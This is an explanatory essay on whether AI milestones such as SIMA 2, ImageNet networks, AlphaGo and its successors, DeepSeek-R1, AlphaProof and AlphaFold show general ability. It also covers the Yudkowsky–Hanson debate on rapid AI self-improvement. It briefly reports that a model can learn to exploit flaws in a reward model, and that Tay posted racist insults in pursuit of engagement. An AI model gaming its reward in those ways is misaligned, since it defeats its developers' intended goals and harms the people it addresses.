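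Much of this breadth seems to come from Gemini. SIMA 2 follows instructions in French and Mandarin, although all its game training was in English. It chops down a tree when shown pictures of an axe and a tree. Gemini had also learned about Minecraft in pretraining, although SIMA 2 had never practised the game. Comparing SIMA 2 with SIMA 1 can't show exactly how much Gemini contributed, because their game training also differed.

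But Gemini could hardly play at all without that game training. Across the ten training worlds, the small version succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and a larger version on 7.0%, even after the SIMA Team had worked hard on the instructions. Knowing what an axe is for did not by itself enable the model to walk to a tree and swing one, so those models did not gain skill at real-time 3D games as a by-product of their other training. By late 2026, general-purpose language models with the right set-up could finish nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's simple games, but in those games the player moves one step at a time and can think between moves.

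Fine-tuning on games also made SIMA 2 worse at other things. Its scores fell by 8% in coding, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science, relative to the original Gemini model. The SIMA Team had mixed ordinary pretraining data into the game training to limit the damage, and considers the losses modest. SIMA 2's general knowledge came first and made its game-playing broad, which is the reverse of the order that someone watching games as a sign of general ability would expect.

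### AlexNet's features

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used as a benchmark for image recognition. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet did far better on it than earlier programs and started the wave of neural-network research that produced the deep Q-network.

Before AlexNet, most image-recognition programs relied on hand-designed features, such as rules for describing edges and textures, but AlexNet learned its own. Each layer of such a network builds on the patterns the previous layer found, and the final layer uses them to choose a label. To reuse the network, a researcher can remove the final layer and feed in pictures from a new task. The remaining layers turn each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple program can learn the new labels from those lists. This soon worked better than hand-designed features, even on tasks very different from the original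 one.

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested whether networks that are more accurate on ImageNet are also more accurate on other images. They took 16 networks, which labelled between 71.6% and 80.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and tested them on 12 other image collections, including food, pets, flowers, aircraft and textures. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new collections was 0.99 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) when they kept the networks' features fixed, and 0.96 when they fine-tuned the whole network on each collection.

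These correlations alone don't show that the trained network transferred, since a good design might do well even without earlier training. Kornblith and colleagues therefore trained each design from scratch on the new images. The correlation fell to 0.55, but was still 0.86 for the larger collections. Fine-tuning a trained network beat starting from scratch in 189 of 192 comparisons, and was usually much faster. The results therefore show both system transfer and method transfer.

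The trained features helped little on some tasks. On a collection of car photographs, fine-tuning gave 93.3% accuracy and training from scratch gave 92.7%. On aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet has more photographs of cars than the car collection does, but it sorts them into only 10 broad types, such as sports cars, while the new task had 196 combinations of make, model and year. Training on ImageNet had therefore not required the network to learn the details that distinguish one car model from another. ImageNet does include many breeds of cats and dogs, and its features helped more with pets.

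The high correlation also depended on how the networks were trained. Some common training tricks changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point but made the features much worse for other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues also tested networks that other researchers had published, each trained in its own way, and found little relationship between ImageNet accuracy and the usefulness of the fixed features.

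### When better scores stopped helping

The 12 collections also resembled ImageNet in that their pictures came from the web. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, instead chose six collections gathered for practical purposes. They fine-tuned 19 networks on each and measured how much accuracy improved as ImageNet scores rose. The table shows the trend among networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet, with every result on a scale from 0 to 100.

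| Images | Task | Gain for each 10-point rise on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope slides | Identify proteins in human cells | 2.9 points |
| Automatic wildlife cameras | Identify animals | 1.1 points |
| Skin photographs | Detect melanoma | 0.5 points |
| Cassava leaves | Diagnose plant diseases | 0.2 points |
| Eye scans | Grade damage from diabetes | 0.1 points |
| Satellite pictures | Classify land use | 0.0 points |

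Most networks already scored above 99% on the satellite pictures, so there was little left to gain. The eye scans left more room for improvement. Adding training images and varying their colours and angles raised scores, and the winners of a public competition did better still. When Fang and colleagues gave an older network and a newer one the same extra help, the two scored the same.

Differences in method don't seem to explain why the two studies disagree. Fang and colleagues repeated one of the earlier tests, which used pictures from the web, and again found a strong correlation. They also ruled out the number of categories, the amount of training data and the size of the networks as likely explanations.

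When Fang and colleagues included the older, weaker networks, starting with AlexNet, accuracy on most of the practical tasks did rise with accuracy on ImageNet. The early gains carried over to most of these tasks, so the results don't mean that the 2012 jump was a false sign. Later gains mostly helped with pictures that resembled ImageNet. Someone who had measured the relationship in 2014 and extended it to every later gain would have been too optimistic about medical scans.

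### Why photographs transferred better than games

Part of the difference comes from the tests. Kansky and colleagues allowed their Breakout player no further training, while the image networks were given thousands of labelled examples from each new task. Gato's failure on Boxing is a fairer comparison because Gato received further training, and its earlier training still did not help.

The variety of the training data matters more. A network that learns only Breakout trains on millions of frames, but they all show the same paddle, ball and bricks, so it can succeed with features that work nowhere else. A network needs more widely useful features to tell apart many kinds of animals, foods and objects in photographs taken from different angles and in different light. Gato's results fit this explanation, since training on everything helped most on two of its four new tasks. Fang and colleagues'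 tests of CLIP, a family of models trained on a more diverse collection of images, also fit it. When they compared networks of the same design, the additional data improved results on wildlife, proteins and cassava.

Overlap between old and new inputs also matters. Almost all photographs share edges, shadows and textures, whereas two Atari games may share little beyond the size of the screen. Fang and colleagues measured how much each image collection differed from ImageNet, and the six practical ones differed more than the web collections. But visual similarity does not reliably predict how well a network will transfer. Better ImageNet networks helped most with microscope slides of proteins, which look nothing like everyday photographs, and hardly helped with ordinary photographs of cassava leaves.

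Performance on other practical tasks was a better guide. For four of the six collections, a network's average score on the other five predicted its accuracy significantly better than its ImageNet score did. The tasks were as different as spotting melanoma and classifying farmland, so a shared subject doesn't explain the result. A hospital choosing a network to read eye scans would have learned more from its results on leaves, animals and satellite pictures than from a few extra points on ImageNet.

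## Reusing a method: Go and what came after it

The board game Go provides the best record of one method being reused on different problems. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Soon afterwards Nielsen asked whether the technical advances behind the victory would have wider use. He set aside the usual reasons for being impressed, such as that Go has more possible positions than chess, or that experts had expected such a win to take another ten years. Those reasons show that the win was difficult and early, but not that its method would be useful elsewhere.

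Nielsen thought this method would be useful. Strong Go players judge positions partly by feel, and describe some as having "good shape". Programmers had tried and failed for decades to turn that feeling into rules like Deep Blue's. AlphaGo learned something like it from examples. Neural networks had also learned to play Atari games and copy painters' styles, so Nielsen saw AlphaGo as the leading edge of a wider development, in which computers learn patterns that nobody can spell out.

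He also warned that AlphaGo's apparent intuition did not mean general AI was close, even though computers could already do logic and the two together seem to cover all of thinking. The word "intuition" refers to many different abilities, and a network that judges Go positions well may be hopeless at judging whether a witness is lying. Neural networks also had known weaknesses. Changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a network misidentify it, and AlphaGo had needed 150,000 human games to learn from.

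### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of play. The same calculation for chess gives a little over 10¹²³. No computer can check them all. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how AlphaGo shortened the search with two neural networks. One let it consider fewer moves at each turn, and the other let it stop looking ahead before the end of the game.

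The policy network proposes moves. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. DeepMind then trained a copy by having it play earlier versions of itself, making moves from games it won more likely and moves from games it lost less likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulations before each move.

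The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same outcome. DeepMind instead had the program play millions of games against itself and trained the network on one position from each.

A tree search combines the two networks:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
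2. It judges that position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game, played to the end by a simpler move-picker.
3. It updates the average result of every move along the line.
4. It repeats this until time runs out, then plays the move it has tried most often.

In the first step, the program always follows the move with the highest score:

score = average result so far + c × policy network's probability ÷ (1 + times tried)

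The constant c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and results run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program has tried move A nine times with an average result of 0.50, and the policy network gives A a probability of 40%. It has tried move B once with a result of 0.45, and the network gives B 20%. A scores 0.50 + 0.40 ÷ 10 = 0.54 and B scores 0.45 + 0.20 ÷ 2 = 0.55, so the program tries B next, although A has done better so far. If that try lowers B's average to 0.30, B's score falls to about 0.37 and the search returns to A. The policy network guides the search at first, but its influence on a move shrinks as the program tries that move more often.

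AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Human knowledge still helped, since AlphaGo's search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the stronger one that had practised against itself. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because people consider a wider variety of promising moves.

### What DeepMind took away

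Nothing in the scoring rule is specific to Go. Over the next three years DeepMind removed more and more of what was.

DeepMind first removed human games from the training data. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017. A single network proposes moves and estimates the winner, and it starts by playing at random. It can still improve because a search finds better moves than the network's first guesses, and because every finished game has a real result. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner, and the improved network then guides a better search. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

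Dropping human games accounted for only part of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol. DeepMind also built AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used some hand-made features. On a rating scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the version that played Lee Sedol rated 3,739, Master 4,858 and a longer-trained AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Most of the improvement therefore came before DeepMind dropped the human games.

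AlphaGo Zero still had some built-in knowledge: the rules, a scoring system, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which allowed for draws and no longer used rotations and reflections, since chess pawns move in only one direction. DeepMind used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), except that it scaled the amount of random exploration to the number of legal moves.

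In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training, and then lost none of 100 games against it. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Each game needed its own network, and according to *Learning to Play*, a network trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well. Like the deep Q-network, AlphaZero showed method transfer but not system transfer.

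The next program, MuZero, looked ahead using learned predictions instead of the game's rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). One part of MuZero turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. Another takes that list and a possible move, and produces a new list and the points the move should earn. A third uses each list to propose moves and estimate the eventual result. The lists don't have to describe the board in a way a person would recognise, as long as the predictions are accurate.

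MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games. It also played 57 Atari games and beat the best earlier program on 42 of them. This considerably widened the range of problems the method could handle, because AlphaZero and its predecessors had needed a perfect set of rules to search with. But looking ahead helped much less on Atari than in Go. MuZero played Atari well even when it examined only one possibility per move, and examining more than about 100 brought no further gain. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its predictions may have been less accurate on Atari.

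### What the recipe still needed

Even MuZero needed an enormous amount of practice to learn. It planned without being given the rules, but it practised inside the real games, and its main Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, or about ten years of continuous play. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its training games. Practice on this scale is practical only if a computer can simulate the task accurately and with little computation.

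In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn says that simulations can teach a robot arm basic physics but miss the details of touching surfaces, so even screwing on a bottle cap requires practice in the real world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, warned in the same article that a learned model of a complex reality is very different from a perfect one.

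The method also needed an unambiguous score. A chess program gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A self-driving car has to reach its destination, obey the law and protect people when outcomes are uncertain, and there is no agreed formula for combining these goals. A badly chosen score can be worse than none. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose goal was to engage people on Twitter, posted racist insults because they were effective at this, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

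In Go and chess both players can see the whole board, whereas a doctor or a negotiator has to act on partial information. The need for full information was a limit of AlphaZero's search more than of self-play in general, since the program Libratus had learned poker by playing against itself and beat four professionals in January 2017.

Two-player games also provide an opponent. A program that plays a copy of itself always faces one of equal strength, so it can start by playing randomly and still win about half its games. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that "games are a very, very unusual thing." Most work doesn't come with an opponent that improves at the same rate as the program.

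DeepMind hoped to use the method beyond games, and in *AlphaGo Zero* Silver and Hassabis (2017) suggested protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. They limited this to "structured problems", and later work mostly stayed within that limit. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) lists a program that controls video compression among MuZero's successors, and a computer can measure the result of that task.

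### Two readings of AlphaGo Zero

Press reports in October 2017 drew larger conclusions. Quanta Magazine (2017) wrote that doing without human knowledge had removed "a primary limit on how smart machines can become". A Guardian report carried by the South China Morning Post called the program a milestone toward general-purpose AI.

The most careful argument about it took place between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. They had been debating since 2008 whether an AI system might "foom", meaning improve itself within weeks or even hours until it far surpassed everything else in the world. Yudkowsky thought this likely. Hanson expected progress to be spread across many firms, with no single system pulling far ahead. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued roughly as follows:

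1. On Hanson's view, powerful AI requires a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts from different companies.
2. If so, a single laboratory with a simple design should not be able to pull far ahead.
3. AlphaGo Zero had a simple design, threw away centuries of human Go knowledge, and got stronger.
4. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any program redesigning itself.
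5. So the result favours the view that better designs can bring fast gains, even across many fields at once.

Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that suits self-play. But he thought that if AI progress had to be slow and piecemeal, even a narrow system should not have improved this way.

Hanson disputed the step from one game to many fields:

1. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data.
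2. To outgrow the rest of the world, an AI system would need abilities about as broad as the world economy.
3. Programmers have always achieved breadth by combining many tools, and most of the difficulty lies in managing the resulting complexity.
4. AlphaGo Zero adds one more tool, but it tells us little about how many more are needed.

Hanson's reply is stronger on breadth. His view had always allowed for a simple tool that mastered one narrow task, so AlphaGo Zero was nearly as likely if he was right as if he was wrong. Yudkowsky had a better case on speed, since the feat came about a decade before many people expected it. He admitted that he too would have lost money betting against it.

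Go is a misleading example of how much human knowledge matters. Everything people know about good Go play follows from a short set of rules, so a program with enough practice can rediscover it. Other knowledge, such as which drugs damage the liver or how to calm a crying baby, can't be worked out from a page of rules. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that the need to learn such facts would protect against rapid gains only if AI systems were also unable to absorb them quickly. He urged people to watch for evidence that AI systems could.

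Hanson was still unimpressed in September 2019, when AI Impacts recorded its *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He agreed that AlphaGo was an unusually large step but thought others in the previous 70 years of computing had been as large. He thought experienced researchers would respond by listing the simplifying assumptions that had made the problem easier, which was a good way to interpret AlphaGo. His estimate that human-level AI was probably at least a century away now looks far too long.

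### How the predictions turned out

Hanson had suggested settling the matter by seeing how complex the broadest AI systems turned out to be. Those systems were language models. Their basic design is simple and works across many subjects, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But their breadth comes from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view and is the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. They also learn from this writing in weeks or months, so Yudkowsky was right to doubt that the process would have to be slow.

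*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written after the release of the language model GPT-4, scored the predictions the two men had made between 2008 and 2013. For the clearest ones, it asked whose readers the following years would have surprised more:

| Question | Closer prediction |
|---|---|
| Would a hand-built database of facts be a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes |
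| Would AI projects find it easy to share what their systems learn? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would an improvement to one AI system help others? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would better algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it |

The review put Hanson slightly ahead overall but did not pick a winner on the question of human knowledge. It counted AlphaGo Zero in Yudkowsky's favour, but counted GPT-4 in Hanson's, along with a DeepMind program for the video game StarCraft II that had needed human games to begin its training.

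Readers challenged several of the scores. One thought that language models were unusually bad at sharing what they had learned, so Yudkowsky should get that point. Another thought Yudkowsky was clearly ahead on how soon AI would arrive and how general its designs would be, and Hanson was clearly ahead on the importance of computing power and large investments. Scoring the topics separately seems fairer than giving a single total, because the two men were right about different things. None of the five clearer scores depends on Go.

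### Reinforcement learning returns

For several years, AlphaGo's method seemed to have little to do with general ability. That changed in 2024, when companies began using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length before answering. One of these models, OpenAI's o3, scored highly on coloured-grid puzzles.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this. It started from a language model that had already finished pretraining, and gave it checkable problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program marked them, mainly on whether they were right. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

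advantage = (answer's mark − average mark of the 16) ÷ spread of the marks

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 answers are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the four right answers.

The model's accuracy on AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average human competitor's. Its answers became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without having been given examples of this. AlphaGo Zero had likewise found its own strategies by practising on problems with a clear result.

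DeepSeek could not start with a blank network, because under the formula every advantage is zero when all 16 answers are wrong, and the model learns nothing. A network that produced random text would almost never solve a competition problem. In Go, one side wins even if both play randomly, so AlphaGo Zero had something to learn from at the start. Pretraining on human text gave DeepSeek's model enough knowledge to be right some of the time.

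Other parts of the Go method did not carry over. DeepSeek's model did not train against an opponent. The company tried a tree search like AlphaGo's but gave it up, because text allows far more continuations than a board game and it was hard to train a network to judge unfinished answers.

The first model DeepSeek trained this way was weak at writing and at answering general questions, so the company added other training. Some of it used rewards from a second model that predicted which answers people would prefer. DeepSeek used those rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because the model could learn to exploit flaws in the second model's predictions if training went on for longer. Go programs don't carry this risk, since the rules of the game determine who won.

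### A game made of proofs

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, is a more direct descendant of AlphaGo. It combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning method and writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean determines exactly what each step leads to and whether a proof has succeeded, as the rules and final score do for moves and games in Go.

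AlphaProof had very little mathematics written in Lean to practise on. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that the company trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs of these statements and trained on each one it found so that it could solve harder problems.

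At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Neither solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaZero's method now worked in mathematics as well as board games, but only with a language model to supply training problems and suggest steps.

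The Go result therefore suggested that AI would do well on problems a computer can simulate and score, provided a system could already solve some of them. It was weak evidence about general ability, because Go suited DeepMind's method so well that DeepMind would probably have mastered the game even if broadly capable AI had still been a century away in 2017. Someone who took AlphaGo Zero as proof that AI no longer needed human knowledge would have been wrong about where the next advance would come from.

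Nielsen ended his 2016 article by wondering whether computers might soon capture the judgement that goes into writing mathematical proofs or stories. AlphaGo's method later helped computers write proofs, which Lean can check. Stories have no equivalent checker, and computers learned to write them by predicting text.

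## Protein folding: a method built around one problem

DeepMind had hoped to use AlphaGo's method on protein folding, but AlphaFold 2, which solved the best-known part of the problem in 2020, used a different one. According to *Know when to fold ’em* (Kahn, 2020), the team's first instinct was to use reinforcement learning, as it had for Go. But proteins have an enormous number of possible shapes and no opponent to practise against. "You're sort of playing against Nature," said Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. The team turned instead to supervised learning, in which a network learns from worked examples.

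### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, in an order set by a gene. The chain folds, sometimes within milliseconds, into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the order of the amino acids fully determines the shape. If so, a computer could in principle work out the shape from the order.

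DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) quotes an estimate that a typical protein could fold in about 10³⁰⁰ ways, which is too many to try one by one. The standard laboratory method for measuring a protein's shape, which fires X-rays at crystals of the protein, takes a year and costs $120,000 per protein, according to an estimate Kahn cites. By 2020 biologists had the sequences of about 180 million proteins but the shapes of only about 170,000.

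People use "protein folding" for several problems. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020) lists predicting the shape of a single chain, the shape of several chains joined together, the shapes one protein can switch between, and the process by which a chain folds. AlphaFold 2 was designed for single chains.

### The 2020 contest

CASP is a contest held every two years to test programs that predict protein shapes. Laboratories supply about 100 proteins whose shapes they have just measured or are still measuring. The teams receive only the sequences, and they can't look up the shapes because the laboratories haven't published them. The 2020 contest was the fourteenth, so it is called CASP14.

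The main score, the global distance test, compares a predicted shape with the measured one. It uses ångströms (Å), which are ten-billionths of a metre; a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains, the score is an average of four percentages:

score = (% within 1 Å + % within 2 Å + % within 4 Å + % within 8 Å) ÷ 4

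Each percentage is the share of amino acids that the program placed within that distance of the right position. If 80% are within 1 Å, 90% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and 99% within 8 Å, the score is 91. A random guess gets about 20, and a prediction with roughly the right overall shape gets about 50. Above about 90, the remaining differences are no larger than the errors expected in laboratory measurements.

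AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and 87.0 on the hardest group of proteins. Kahn reports that the best predictions by other teams averaged about 75 on a protein of moderate difficulty. CASP ranks teams by how many standard deviations each of their predictions beats the average entry by, summed over all the proteins. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives totals of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up, the laboratory of David Baker, a leading designer of proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) puts the typical error in backbone position at 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

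AlphaFold 2 was a real improvement on DeepMind's earlier AlphaFold, which had won in 2018 but matched laboratory accuracy on only about three of 104 proteins. AlphaFold 2 did so on about two thirds, according to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that CASP's proteins are harder on average than newly measured ones chosen at random. But every task was to predict another protein's structure, so the result showed only what Chollet calls local generalisation.

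### How AlphaFold 2 works

The program goes through four stages:

1. It searches databases for related proteins, often from other species, and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together across the relatives, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in only one of them would spoil the fit. The program also looks up the known shapes of similar proteins, if there are any.
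2. A network called the Evoformer works on two tables, one of the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. It has 48 layers of processing, and each uses both tables to improve the other. It also compares pairs in threes. If A is 5 Å from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 Å apart, so the entries for A–B and B–C help to correct the one for A–C.
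3. Another network, the structure module, places the atoms. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and moves and turns them into position. It can pull the chain apart for a while, which lets it adjust every part at once.
4. The program feeds the result back in and repeats the process several times. It also estimates how reliable each part of the final shape is.

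DeepMind trained the networks on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein shapes that laboratories had measured over decades. It then used a trained version to predict shapes for about 350,000 more sequences, and added the most reliable predictions to the training examples. DeepMind also trained the networks to fill in hidden amino acids, much as a language model predicts missing words.

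The Evoformer relies on attention, a general technique that lets a network learn which parts of its input to weigh most heavily. Attention had already succeeded in language processing. But most of what was new in AlphaFold 2 was specific to molecules. Comparing evolutionary relatives works only for things that evolved, and Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when the program had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

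AlphaFold 2 relied on comparing related protein sequences, moving amino acids into position and training on the Protein Data Bank, none of which would have helped it forecast the weather. AlphaZero, by contrast, could switch from Go to chess with new rules and fresh training. Because so much of AlphaFold 2's design was specific to one problem, as with Deep Blue, the likelihood ratio for this jump should be low.

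### What carried over to other molecules

Soon after AlphaFold 2's release, other researchers found that simple changes to the input let the trained system predict how separate proteins fit together, which DeepMind had not designed it to do. This was system transfer, though only to a neighbouring problem. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021) describes another system, RoseTTAFold, which Baker's laboratory built on related ideas. It came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

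AlphaFold 3 extended the method to DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules such as drugs. To do this, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, removed or shrank several of the parts that were specific to proteins:

| Part of AlphaFold 2 | Where it could work | In AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of related sequences | Molecules that evolved | Much smaller |
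| Table of pairs, corrected in threes | Objects with positions in space | Largely unchanged |
| A rigid piece for each amino acid | Proteins | Gone; the network places atoms directly |
| Penalties for chemically impossible shapes | Proteins | Gone from the main training |
| Training on the Protein Data Bank | Molecules in the collection | Still the main source |

AlphaFold 3 places atoms using diffusion, a method also common in image generators. During training, DeepMind adds random errors to the known positions of atoms, and the network learns to undo them. To make a prediction, the network starts with random positions and corrects them step by step. This method doesn't depend on amino acids, so it works for other molecules too.

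The new program beat specialised tools in all but one of the categories tested. With the simpler method, however, the network tended to produce neat structures for parts of proteins that are really floppy. Abramson and colleagues reduced the problem by training the network on predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold, which showed those parts as long loops.

Even within AlphaFold 3's single network, skills did not all improve together. Some peaked early and began to decline, probably because there were too few training examples for them, while others still needed more training. The team had to adjust the mix of examples to balance them. AlphaFold 3 covers many kinds of molecule because DeepMind trained it on many kinds, not because it learned one and could then handle the rest.

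Later systems extended the work towards designing proteins and drugs. Predicting shapes can help designers test a proposed sequence on a computer before making the protein. AlQuraishi noted that biologists had already designed proteins with a program much like the first AlphaFold. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that DeepMind launched, announced a drug-design system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how proteins and small molecules fit together.

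In May, the research organisation Biohub (2026) released ESMC, a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences instead of text. A companion program, ESMFold2, predicts protein shapes, and Biohub has used the models to design proteins that attach to chosen targets in laboratory experiments. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes the large public atlas of proteins released with the models.

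ESMC is a clear case of method transfer, but the method came to biology from language research. The attention technique in AlphaFold 2 also came from language research, and diffusion was a standard method before AlphaFold 3 used it. Protein research gained a great deal from general AI methods, but there is much less evidence that it has contributed to general AI in return.

Success at CASP also left other problems in structural biology unsolved. Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (August 2026) that researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules will bind to them. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said such problems "certainly aren't fully solved yet."

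### What people took the result to mean

The announcement prompted a short debate about general AI on the forum LessWrong, under adamShimi's *[Linkpost] AlphaFold* (2020). A commenter called dxu called the result "another update in favor of shorter timelines", a reason to expect general AI sooner. adamShimi thought it "doesn't really improve capabilities" and that GPT-3, from the same year, seemed more directly relevant to the risk from AI.

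adamShimi's contrast has held up well. AlphaFold's successors still work on molecules, while broad ability came from language models like GPT-3. The people who built AlphaFold turned out to be more portable than the program. Google DeepMind has dissolved the team, and John Jumper, who led it, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic, which makes general-purpose language models.

dxu's view also had some merit. AlQuraishi, who had built a rival program, had not expected scores above 90 on most proteins until the late 2020s. When an expert is that wrong about a hard problem, it is reasonable to wonder whether forecasts for other uses of neural networks are also too slow, and many were. But this was evidence about the speed of progress in neural networks generally. GPT-3 also relied on attention, so AlphaFold 2 should have only slightly changed the views of anyone who had already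 taken GPT-3 into account.

Kahn predicted that protein folding would not be the last great scientific mystery that AI solved. The prediction was right if one counts the longstanding mathematical conjecture that GPT-5.6 Sol proved, but GPT-5.6 Sol is a general-purpose model, not a program built around one problem. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) present AlphaFold as the "first proof point" for Hassabis's plan to use AI to solve scientific problems. AlphaFold is good evidence that a strong team can build a program for one well-chosen problem, but much weaker evidence that a single program will be able to handle all scientific problems.

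Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion in *AGI Ruin* (2022), noting that after AlphaFold 2, critics less often asked how even a superintelligent AI could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in about 11 days on 128 processor cores, so the problem was far easier than those critics had supposed. This is evidence about what a very capable AI could do in biology, but not about when such an AI will exist.

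### Importance and generality

Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) called AlphaFold the biggest AI breakthrough in science to date, and later that year Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Such an achievement can look like a larger step towards general AI than a win at a board game. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson lists AlphaFold with Claude and ChatGPT among the systems about to upend the world's economy.

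Solving an important problem doesn't make a system general, because a problem's importance depends on what people can do with the answer rather than on what else the system can do. If proteins had turned out to be useless to medicine, AlphaFold 2 would have won no Nobel Prize, but it would have been exactly as general as it is now. DeepMind also had practical reasons for choosing this problem. Moult told Randolph that the company wanted one where it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. Protein folding had checkable answers and decades of public data, and many important problems have neither.

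A system can also matter a great deal without being general. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who had been stuck on one protein for almost a decade, worked out its structure within half an hour by using AlphaFold 2's prediction to interpret his old X-ray data. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predicted shapes for free, and researchers have used AlphaFold's predictions in work on a malaria vaccine and hardier crops. AlQuraishi expected little short-term effect on new medicines, however, because most of the cost of developing a drug comes after the stage where protein shapes help.

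One commenter on adamShimi's post warned that any advance in bioengineering might make biological weapons easier to create. The concern is stronger for models that design new proteins than for one that predicts the shapes of existing ones. AI companies set thresholds for biological risk in their general-purpose models, but a specialised biological model could add to that risk even if it scored zero on every test of general ability.

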